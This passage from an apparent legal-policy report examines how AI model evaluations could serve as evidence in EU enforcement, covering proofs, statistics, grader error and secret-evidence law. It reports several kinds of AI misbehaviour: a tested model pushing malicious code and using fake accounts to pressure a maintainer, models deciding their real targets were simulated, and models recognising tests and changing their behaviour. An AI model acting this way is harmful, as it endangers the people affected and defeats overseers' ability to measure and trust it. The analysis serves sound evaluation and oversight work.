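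*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for a one-off audit that others may want to recheck, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware. In an AI case today, an enclave is usually more practical because it can run larger models and longer tests and can keep the authority's questions secret.

### What a valid certificate or proof leaves open

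None of these methods proves that a test was fair. A developer can obtain a valid certificate by using easy questions or by picking a good result from many attempts. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one developer tried 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking and published the best score. An authority could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to register each test before it starts and to report every result. Experts would still have to judge whether the questions measure the danger in dispute.

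The committed model may also differ from the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may want to show evaluators one version and sell another. South and colleagues propose that users or auditors challenge the provider to prove that a particular past answer came from the committed weights. If a provider secretly used another model for 1 percent of its answers, 300 random challenges would catch at least one such answer with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose. At Sable's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19.

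Providers could also serve customers from enclaves and attach a certificate to each answer, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. But *Beyond Training* (September 2026) noted that Google did not offer this for Gemini through its ordinary service, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a service.

The commitment should include the system prompt and any filters as well as the weights. The proof systems replace the original model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. In Solberg's test, this version's preferred next token matched the original's only 86.3 percent of the time. A proof about the whole-number version is good evidence about the product only if customers get that version.

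A commitment to a training collection does not prove that the collection is complete. A developer could leave out a library of pirated books, commit to everything else and truthfully prove that the collection contains no pirated books. Only a proof of training, which shows that the weights came from the committed data, would expose the omission, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such proofs as prototypes. One earlier system that Liang and colleagues cite needs about 15 minutes per training step for a model with 10 million weights, and large models take a great many steps to train. As in *Bartz*, ordinary documents are much more likely to reveal the missing books.

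### Acceptance by courts and authorities

Since 2017, US federal rules of evidence have let a qualified person certify in writing that a digital copy is authentic, typically by comparing hashes. EU law presumes that a qualified electronic time stamp, issued by an approved provider, shows the correct date and that the data have not changed since. A developer that had its commitment stamped this way would have strong evidence of when it fixed its weights.

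No court or enforcement authority is widely known to have relied on an enclave certificate or a zero-knowledge proof of a model's test result. The trials with the British and Singaporean institutes come closest to official use, but those institutes test models and do not impose fines. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* proposes that an appeal board could check a certificate when an applicant disputes an AI-assisted grant decision.

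The Commission could try the method first, since the AI regulation lets it specify the technical means of access to a model. It could require the developer to run the agreed software in an enclave with a neutral host, which would answer some of the trade associations' objections to handing over weights. In court, the certificate would probably count as expert evidence. The judges would need someone to explain what the signature covers. Unlike many of the defence experts in the DNA cases, that person could inspect the software, because it is open source. The accused company could still invoke the *UPS* judgment and demand to know how the Office chose the requests and what it counted as a refusal.

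## Checking and disputing an evaluation

A certificate from a secure enclave can prove that a model got a particular score on a test, but the accused company may still think that the test was unfair or that the score proves little. The company's expert must find out which choices the testers made and whether another reasonable choice would have changed the result. The expert can do much of this by reading transcripts and recalculating the score, without running the model again.

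In a hypothetical case, a developer's risk report states that its coding agent leaves the network it has permission to use in at most 1 percent of tasks. The AI Office tests the agent on 40 scenarios, ten times each. An AI grader, a second model that reads each transcript and decides whether the agent broke the rule, flags 12 of the 400 runs, or 3 percent. In its preliminary findings, the Office accuses the developer of understating the risk, because this rate is three times the stated maximum.

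*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows where such a test is vulnerable. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The researchers replayed the incident in simulation and tested eight models on 100 similar scenarios. They were not building a case against anyone, and they are open about the study's weak points.

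### The model, the tasks and the software around them

The expert should first check that the authority tested the right model with the right settings, because a mistake there could end the dispute. AISI ran its models without the filters that block hacking, and nearly all of them at their highest reasoning setting. This is a sensible way to find out what a model might do, but customers may get something different. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions that the company's general-release models come with such filters. If the Office in the invented case had switched off a filter, its 3 percent and the developer's 1 percent might both be correct, because they would describe different products. The expert could settle this by checking the configuration file and the system prompt.

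Unrepresentative tasks are harder to spot. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises a well-known chart from the evaluator METR that shows the length of tasks AI models can complete. Of the 170 tasks behind the chart, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 are programming tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are complex research tasks that take at least eight hours. The article argues that METR had a better result, based on more realistic tasks, and should have made that its headline result.

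The person who picks the tasks can also skew the result without meaning to. In February, METR (2026) described how this happened in its own study of whether AI tools speed up programmers. The programmers chose which tasks to submit, and some held back jobs they would have hated to do without AI. In the invented case, if the testers drafted 200 scenarios and kept the 40 in which an earlier model had misbehaved most often, the 3 percent would overstate the risk in ordinary use. The expert can learn this only from the rejected scenarios and the notes on why the testers dropped them.

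A test of skill can also mislead if the model has seen the answers. Bucknall and colleagues mention GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, which is less impressive if its training data included many drawings of animals in that language. A developer accused of releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills could search the training data for the test's solutions. If it found them, it could argue that the model had memorized the attack and could not have invented it.

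The software around the model may push it towards a violation. Each of AISI's 100 scenarios opened with a message that described earlier, failed attempts at the task. Long tasks often include such summaries because a model can keep only a limited amount of text in view. A developer could still object that a list of failed legitimate methods makes the model more likely to try an illegitimate one. The developer's expert would need the exact opening messages, and could then rerun some scenarios without them.

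Järviniemi and colleagues found a clearer problem in the summary from the original incident. It contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people as part of a simulation. The researchers replaced these with neutral wording before replaying the incident. If an authority had left them in, the developer could fairly have objected that the test misled its model.

The software can also hold a model back. AISI's scenarios gave each model up to a million tokens. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reasoned at greater length than the others and reached that limit in 153 of 200 runs. It tried to deliver malicious code in 8 percent of runs, and the researchers think a longer test might have produced a higher figure. Fixing the software could therefore leave an accused company worse off.

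Discarded runs are another possible source of error. Suppose the Office had started 460 runs and discarded 60 because the agent stopped early. If the agent stopped to avoid a forbidden step, those 60 runs are evidence of good behaviour, and the violation rate is 12 in 460, or 2.6 percent. If it crashed halfway through a break-in, some of the 60 may be violations.

Test runs can be missing from a file even if nobody hid them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models might have reached the internet during tests, and reported three incidents in July. Its AI-assisted search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while collecting files for METR. An authority's search could fail in the same way, so the expert should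 ask for a log of every run started and compare it with the transcripts in the file.

### What 12 violations in 400 runs prove

Even if the Office made none of these mistakes, 400 runs are only a sample of what the agent might do. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard calculation, puts the true rate between about 1.7 and 5.2 percent. The developer's figure of 1 percent is below that range, so the Office seems to have proved its point.

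The calculation assumes that each run is a separate piece of evidence, but the Office ran each of 40 scenarios ten times. Suppose the expert obtains the results for each scenario and finds that seven of the 12 violations came from one scenario, four from another and one from a third. The correlation between results within a scenario is then about 0.5, where 0 means that repeats are unrelated and 1 means that they always agree.

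The effective number of runs is

runs ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation) = 400 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 400 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 73

With 73 runs' worth of information, the interval widens to about 0.9 to 9.8 percent. It now includes the developer's 1 percent, but also rates almost ten times as high. The Office can no longer use the interval to prove that the risk report was wrong, and the developer can't use it to prove that the report was right.

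Repeating each scenario more times would add little information. If the Office ran each scenario 100 times, it would have 4,000 runs but only about 79 runs' worth of information. If it wrote 400 different scenarios and ran each once, it could count all 400 runs in full. The result also depends heavily on the one scenario that produced seven violations. If that scenario turned out to contain misleading instructions, the Office would have to drop it, leaving five violations in 390 runs, or 1.3 percent.

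Published results often come from few runs. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 original runs, or 21 percent. If those runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be 11 to 35 percent. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a model's probabilities for its next word reduce the need to draw many answers. The accused company has these probabilities for its own model, so when a test consists of a single answer, such as whether the model refuses a request, its expert could calculate how likely a refusal was.

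The grader makes mistakes too. Suppose a check against human readers shows that it catches 90 percent of real violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean runs. If the true rate is *p*, the share of runs it flags is 0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.03 gives

*p* = (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ (0.9 − 0.02) ≈ 0.011

The corrected rate is about 1.1 percent, or four or five real violations in 400 runs. The grader would catch about four of them, and its other eight flags would be false alarms. When violations are rare, most of a grader's flags can be wrong even if it correctly clears 98 percent of clean runs.

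The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the human readers measured the grader's false-alarm rate. If they checked 100 clean runs and found that the grader had wrongly flagged two, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 7 percent. At 0.6 percent, the corrected rate is 2.7 percent, close to the Office's figure. At 3 percent or more, false alarms alone could explain every flag.

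Both sides can read the 12 flagged transcripts. If they agree that eight of those runs were clean, they don't need the formula for those eight. They would still have to read a random sample of the other 388 for violations that the grader missed, and finding any could hurt the developer's case.

AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5 to classify every result. Opus 5 also simulated the outside world in the tests and was one of the eight models tested. If the Office relied on this set-up against OpenAI, the company could object that a competitor's product had run and graded the test. To check the grading, OpenAI would need the grader's instructions and a sample that people had graded without seeing the grader's answers. Checking the grader on other material may not be enough, because Cen and colleagues note that the accuracy of machine-learning systems can change considerably when the inputs change. A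 grader that does well on customer chats may do badly on hacking transcripts.

The scoring rule also needs checking. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident, they sorted runs into five categories and then merged these into two. Their "continued attacking" group covers runs in which the model completed a harmful action, attempted one or only prepared for one. Scored this way, 42 percent of the ten models' runs were attacks. A developer would want the five original counts, since the rule it is accused of breaking may not cover preparation.

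The wording of the question also affected the results. The researchers asked the models whether attacking would harm a real person, then compared their answers with their behaviour. Six of the seven models in that comparison frequently attacked even though they had said it would. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. If an authority reported results for only one wording, the defence would have good reason to test the other.

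### Models that suspect a test

None of these checks deals with a model that behaves differently because it detects signs of a test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI finds that its newer models can often recognise a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports a wider problem that AISI found when testing models before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

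A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack a target because it believes no one will get hurt, and the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves better than usual because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. An accused company will cite the first effect when its model fails, and the authority will cite the second when the company offers its own clean results.

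In AISI's 100 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident because they were not confident in its results. They kept it in the larger study with a warning, and added that its attacks went beyond its instructions even in a simulated world. OpenAI could cite the warning in its defence, and an authority could cite the remark about the attacks in reply.

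Anthropic's later models raise the opposite problem. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later models also said far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends), which Mythos 5 said in only 2 percent of runs. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater suspicion explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Until somebody settles this, a developer that cites a new model's good scores as proof that it has fixed a problem can expect the Office to question whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test.

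An expert can begin by separating the runs in which the agent mentioned a simulation from those in which it did not. Suppose the agent in the invented case mentioned one in 100 of its 400 runs, and eight of the 12 violations occurred in those 100. The violation rate is then 8 percent in the runs where it mentioned a simulation and 1.3 percent in the rest. The developer would say that only the lower figure describes real use.

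This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model may decide that its target is fake in order to finish the job. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 took a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not a real person, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers collected was for carrying on. They also inserted up to 16 corrections into the model's notes, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was real. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

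A model can also suspect it is in a simulation when it is doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this happened in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. In the original incident, the people Mythos 5 described as simulated were real. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right for an accusation that a model can do harm, but it is less convincing for an accusation about how often it does, because a rate measured while a model suspects a simulation may not hold when customers use it.

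The expert could test the defence better by correcting whatever can reveal the simulation, such as inconsistent data or odd tool responses, and seeing whether the violation rate falls. This requires the tool responses and the model's full reasoning text. Many providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, and even AISI had the full text for only 100 of its 600 Mythos 5 runs. Its percentages on what Mythos 5 was thinking in that study are based on those 100.

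AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a small number of researchers from both could analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could read versions without the sensitive details. AISI also shared transcripts with METR for an independent review. An authority could use this arrangement too, but the published results rest on the unredacted transcripts, so someone with only the redacted ones could not fully check the results.

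| Objection | What to ask for | What the expert does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong version or settings | Hash of the weights, system prompt, filter and reasoning settings | Compares them with the product named in the accusation |
| Unrepresentative tasks | Every scenario drafted, and the reasons for rejecting some | Compares the chosen ones with ordinary use |
| Software that pushed or hampered the model | Opening messages, tool responses, limits on text and time | Repeats a few scenarios with one change at a time |
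| Too few runs | Results for each scenario and repeat | Recalculates the interval |
| Errors by an AI grader | The grader's instructions, its record against human readers, all transcripts | Reads every flagged run and a random sample of the rest |
| Discarded runs | Log of every run started, with reasons for discarding | Puts them back and recalculates |
| A model that suspected a test | Full reasoning text and tool responses | Compares runs with and without suspicion, then removes the clues |

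Some of these requests would expose the authority's hidden test items, which it may have good reason to refuse.

### Evidence from inside the model

The model under investigation writes the reasoning text, which may not reliably explain why the model acted. Researchers therefore also search the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, for signs that it recognised a test.

A probe is the simplest tool. Researchers might collect 1,000 texts from tests and 1,000 from ordinary use, record the model's activations for each, and have a program find the weighting of those numbers that best separates the two groups. The probe can then score new texts, and the researchers count a text as one the model treats as a test if its score is above a threshold they choose.

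The probe may have learned to detect something other than whether a text is a test. If the test texts are tidy and numbered and the ordinary ones are full of typing errors, it may only detect tidiness. The expert can check this by running the probe on tidy customer messages and untidy tests. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that it affects what the model does. A probe could probably also detect whether a text is in French, but that would not mean that the model breaks rules because of the language.

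Anthropic has published results of this kind that go further. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the company scored Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals examined each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The score was 6 or more in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

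cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, in size or direction. In a legal case that gap would matter a great deal. An authority could cite the 43 percent as proof that the good audit results are unreliable, and the developer could answer that the model may have behaved just as well in the other 57 percent. The developer's expert would also ask how many transcripts the judge scored 5, because a slightly different cut-off might produce a very different figure.

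Steering is meant to test what causes a model's behavior. While the model runs, researchers add a list of numbers to its activations to strengthen or weaken a particular pattern. Suppose, as an invented example, that they weaken the pattern for "this is a test" and violations rise from 3 to 9 percent. It then seems that the model's suspicion of being tested had been reducing violations. But adding almost any large list of numbers disturbs a model. If a random list of the same size raised the rate to 8 percent, most of the increase would come from that disturbance, and the experiment would provide very little evidence about suspicion. A report on steering is therefore easy to challenge if it leaves out random controls or gives the result at only one strength.

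To repeat the work, a challenger needs:

- the exact model version, because a probe built for one version may fail on the next;
- the place in the model where the researchers took their measurements;
- the texts they used to build the probe, and others they kept back to test it;
- the probe itself and its threshold;
- for steering, the added numbers, every strength tried and all the outputs.

Apart from the model, none of this takes up much space. If a model has 10,000 activations at the point of measurement, a simple probe consists of about 10,000 numbers and would fit in an email. An accused developer could test it on its own model within days. A rival or complainant would need hosted access to the weights. Without it, they could only criticise the method on paper. An authority should use internal evidence to support evidence of what a model did, not as the only proof of a breach.

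### A finding whose basis outsiders cannot see

The best-known outside finding based mostly on secret evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. It assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

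METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

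Outsiders can check part of the case. METR's main public measure, based on a collection of test scores, shows progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR says the lower figure may arise because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to such tests than others. An economist defending a company would use a range that wide to dispute the estimate.

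The redacted evidence is harder to weigh than the public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes the stronger case. METR is more cautious, writing that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. A judge should probably not treat secrecy as a sign that evidence is strong.

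The two versions of Anthropic's risk report show how much redaction can change a reader's impression. In the public version, from August, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. If an authority gave an accused company a summary like that, the company would not know what it had to answer.

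METR could point this out only because it had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In March, METR (2026) had read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and commented publicly on whether its evidence was adequate. In May, METR (2026) found that another risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought that a staff survey behind the report provided little evidence because of the sample size, how the questions were framed and how finely they divided the possible answers. A defence expert would raise the same objections, and they suggest that an outsider with enough access will not simply endorse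 what it is shown.

The weight METR's conclusion deserves in an enforcement case depends on whom it is used against. If the AI Office relied on it against Anthropic, the company could hardly complain that it had not seen its own data, although it would need METR's calculations. If the Office used it against OpenAI, to show what a well-run competitor knows about its own progress, OpenAI's outside advisers would have to see the redacted evidence. Otherwise, the Office should rely only on the public part, where the plausible range includes 1.1, or almost no acceleration. METR's independence makes its opinion more credible than a developer's account of itself, but it gives the accused nothing to test. A court may also wonder how free an evaluator is to criticise a company whose permission it needs for its next visit.

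In its reviews, METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion draws on evidence that the public cannot see. Authorities could do the same in their preliminary findings, and would then quickly see how much of their case remained without the marked passages.

### The authority's replies

An authority that has disclosed its records can ask the company the same questions, because the defence can tune a re-run to produce a result just as easily as the authority could tune the original. The company's expert can try several system prompts, tool settings and sets of scenarios, then submit the combination that produced the fewest violations.

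Luck alone would often give the company's expert a violation rate well below the agent's true rate. Suppose the true rate is 3 percent and the expert runs 100 independent tasks. The chance of finding no more than one violation is about 19 percent. If the expert runs the 100 tasks five times without changing anything, the chance of at least one result of 1 percent or lower is about two in three. The authority should therefore ask how many re-runs the company made and see all of them. It can also agree in advance to accept a re-run if the company first files a plan stating the scenarios, settings and number of runs, and then reports the result whatever it is.

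A perfect result also does not prove that a model is safe. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in AISI's 300 runs. When a test records no such attempts, the upper end of the 95 percent range for the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so the true rate could still be about 1 percent. The 300 runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times. If the repeats always agreed, they would be only as informative as 100 runs, and the true rate could be 3 percent. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models that often suspected a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its case, that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

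The case may also not depend on the exact rate. If a reading of the 12 transcripts confirms only four violations, the Office can no longer say that the true rate is three times the stated maximum. But it could still prove that the agent leaves its permitted network, which would be enough to support an accusation that the developer had never considered that possibility. The Office would have to tell the company about the changed accusation and let it respond, as the *UPS* judgment requires for a changed model.

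Finally, the Office can ask for the basis of the developer's own figure. Suppose the company had run 100 tasks before release, found one violation and written "at most 1 percent" in its risk report. The 95 percent interval for one violation in 100 runs is about 0.2 to 5.4 percent, which includes the Office's 3 percent, so the two tests would not contradict each other. The developer would have shown that the Office could not prove its 3 percent figure, but the same calculation would also show that the developer had no basis for calling 1 percent a maximum.

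## Evidence the authority itself must keep secret

A company that disputes a model test will ask for the questions, the transcripts and the scoring notes. The authority may want to refuse because its questions lose their value once the developer has seen them, and because a transcript may contain instructions that would help an attacker. It may also hold information that a security service supplied on condition that nobody else sees it.

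### Test questions, dangerous results and intelligence

Test designers already hold questions back from developers. ARC-AGI is a set of reasoning puzzles for AI models, and Bucknall and colleagues note that its creators tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" part of it. The creators kept a fully private part in reserve because a developer could record any puzzle sent to its servers. A developer can also distort a result if it knows only the scoring rule. If it learned that the authority counted only refusals of dangerous requests, it could raise its model's score by training the model to refuse harmless requests too.

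Secrecy can also make a test worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early audit by the group now called METR. After reading the final report, the company realised it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their method.

The authority's claim to secrecy is weak if it left the company's logging on during the test, because the company then already has the test questions.

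Dangerous results must be kept from far more people than the accused company. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the public faced no immediate threat. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the announcement followed a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

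In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, neither of which affected any system in use. One weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very common encryption method.

An authority could prove that an attack like the one on HAWK works without explaining it. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that such an attack is extremely easy to check, because anyone with the code can run it against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. The authority would not have to hand over the code. A court's expert could create a new key, give the authority only the public half and ask it to sign a message chosen by the expert. A valid signature would prove that the attack works.

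It would not prove that the model found the attack without human help, which the developer might well dispute. The transcripts that could settle the question also contain the method. The AES result is harder to check because it only speeds up an attack. According to the blog post, computer-checked proofs can help, but a human expert often still has to check whether the theorem states the right thing. Someone independent would therefore have to see the details.

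Intelligence raises a different problem, because the authority may never receive the underlying evidence. Article 346 of the EU's main treaty, reprinted in the European Commission's *EU Competition Law Rules Applicable to Merger Control* (2014), lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A national intelligence service might tell the Commission that criminals had used a model to plan an attack but refuse to say how it knew.

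### Article 8(5)

Under Article 8(5) of the European Commission's procedural regulation, a company's right to see the file does not extend to "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of public bodies including the Commission, the AI Board (which represents the member states), the scientific panel, and national and other competent authorities. The Commission may still disclose and use information necessary to prove an infringement. The EU's merger rules contain a similar exclusion, quoted in a judgment on the case-law database BAILII, but it covers the internal documents of only the Commission and national authorities.

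The article does not mention test questions or transcripts, so the reason for the exclusion helps determine whether it covers them. The European Union's note to the OECD explains that in competition cases internal documents "can be neither incriminating nor exculpatory", because the Commission cannot rely on them as evidence. If the Commission accuses a developer based on a transcript in which a model plans an attack on a power station, the transcript becomes evidence and that reason no longer applies.

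The Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file in competition cases supports this reading. It gives parties access to the results of any study the Commission ordered for a case, and to the study's terms of reference and method. The notice does not apply to AI cases, but a model evaluation by an outside expert is very similar to such a study.

| Material | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
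| Questions, transcripts and scoring rules behind a finding | Open, at least to outside advisers | The Commission needs them to prove the infringement |
| Runs of the same test in which the model behaved well | Open, but the company may have to go to court | Article 8(5) mentions only proof of an infringement, while the case law also protects evidence that might help the defence |
| Questions in reserve for later tests | Closed | No accusation depends on them |
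| Officials' emails about how to word a question | Closed | They belong to the Commission's own deliberations |
| The scientific panel's discussions before an alert | Closed | An alert can start an investigation but does not prove a breach |
| A report from a security service | Closed, unless the Commission relies on it | The court would want to know what supports it |

For hidden questions, the ordinary confidentiality ring solves most of the problem, because only the outside advisers would see them.

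The regulation deals less well with dangerous results. The exception that lets the Commission withhold documents from the advisers covers only harm to the party that submitted them. If the Commission's own testers wrote a transcript, nobody submitted it, and a leak would harm the public. To withhold such a transcript from the advisers, the Commission would have to argue that it was confidential information under Article 8(5), and then explain how it could use the transcript against the company. The safer course would be to let the advisers read it at the Commission's premises, which Article 8(3) allows.

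### What EU judges require

Two 2013 judgments set the EU's minimum standard for secret evidence. Both concern individuals and terrorism, so a company would have to rely on them by analogy.

In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived lawfully in Britain for 15 years with his British wife and their children. In 2006 the British government refused to let him back in on grounds of public security. A special tribunal upheld the refusal, saying that he had been told "little of the case against" him and that its full reasons were in a judgment he could not read.

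The Court ruled that he must in any event learn the essence of the grounds. A state could withhold the supporting evidence if disclosure would endanger someone or reveal how its security services investigate, but it had to prove that danger to a judge. The British Court of Appeal applied the ruling in 2014 and, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014), held that the need for confidentiality could not justify withholding the essence of the grounds.

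The other judgment, usually called *Kadi II*, is available on BAILII. In 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's court set out what judges should do when an authority relies on secret evidence:

1. They ask the authority for the evidence behind its reasons. It may not refuse them on grounds of secrecy.
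2. They decide whether there is a good reason to hide the evidence from the person concerned.
3. If there is not, and the authority still won't disclose it, they ignore it.
4. If there is, they look for a compromise, such as a summary. They also consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.

The burden of proof is on the authority. The Commission failed to meet it because it had received no evidence from the UN, only a summary with five allegations. The court found one of them too vague to answer. That allegation was that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists, but it did not name the firms or the extremists, or give dates. The other four were specific enough, and Kadi answered them in detail. The Commission had no evidence to support them, so the court upheld the General Court's earlier annulment of his listing.

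An AI Office that received a one-page warning from a security service would be in the same position as the Commission in *Kadi II*. If the warning were precise, the company could answer it, and that answer could defeat the accusation if the service refused to supply anything more.

Under this standard, the accused may receive only a few sentences giving the essence of the grounds, and the judges must test the secret evidence without an opponent to point out its faults. Even those few sentences may reveal a government's source. The British court had asked what to do in that situation, and the EU judges still required disclosure.

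The EU's General Court has had a procedure for security material since 2015. Its rules let it base a judgment on documents that one side has not seen, but only as far as strictly necessary. It must then take into account that this side could not comment on them. The procedure covers material that bears on the security of the EU or its member states, or on their international relations. A recipe for a biological weapon would probably qualify, but a list of test questions that the Commission wants to reuse probably would not.

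The purpose of the decision matters too. In *Kadi II* the court said that one well-supported reason could be enough to keep someone on the sanctions list, because the measure was preventive. An urgent order to keep a dangerous model off the market is also preventive, so judges might accept a summary of secret evidence there. A fine is a punishment, so the Commission will find it much harder to defend one based on evidence the company has never seen.

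### Special advocates in the UK

Under British law, the government's chief legal adviser can appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, to argue about the secret evidence on the excluded person's behalf. In the tribunal that heard ZZ's case, special advocates could attend the closed hearings, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The government also had to show them material that helped ZZ.

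The special advocate may talk freely to the person only before reading the secret material. After that, the advocate needs the tribunal's permission to communicate, and the government can object. The person may still write through a lawyer, but without permission the advocate may only acknowledge the letter.

British courts have also tried to guarantee a gist, a summary that the person can answer. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under severe restrictions must be told enough to give their special advocates effective instructions. The courts have not extended this requirement to every kind of case.

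In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the Supreme Court held that judges could not introduce this procedure on their own, because such a departure from a fair trial needed Parliament's approval. Bisher Al Rawi and other former prisoners at Guantánamo Bay had sued the British security services for damages, and the government wanted to defend itself with secret evidence. Parliament approved the procedure for civil cases involving national security in the Justice and Security Act 2013. As passed, the Act applied to the High Court and the courts above it but not to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, where companies challenge many of the CMA's decisions. It also covers only national security, so a British authority could not use it merely to protect a test.

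In 2011 dozens of special advocates told the government that closed proceedings were inherently unfair. One of their main complaints was that they could not ask the person whose interests they represented for an innocent explanation. Secret hearings may also achieve little. The Supreme Court held its first in 2013, in a case brought by Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of British financial markets. The judges found nothing in the secret material that affected their reasoning, and the bank won.

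A special advocate would be more useful in a dispute over a model test than in a terrorism case, because any competent expert can notice that the testers gave a model hints, while only the suspect can explain why he was in a particular flat in Belgium. The advocate would need a machine-learning expert with security clearance. Some points would still need the developer's engineers, who might be the only people who know that the tested version had a faulty filter for a week.

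### Ralls and the Classified Information Procedures Act

*Ralls v Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) is the closest of these precedents to an AI enforcement case, because it concerned a company and a commercial decision. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned wind farms in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy uses. The Committee, a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

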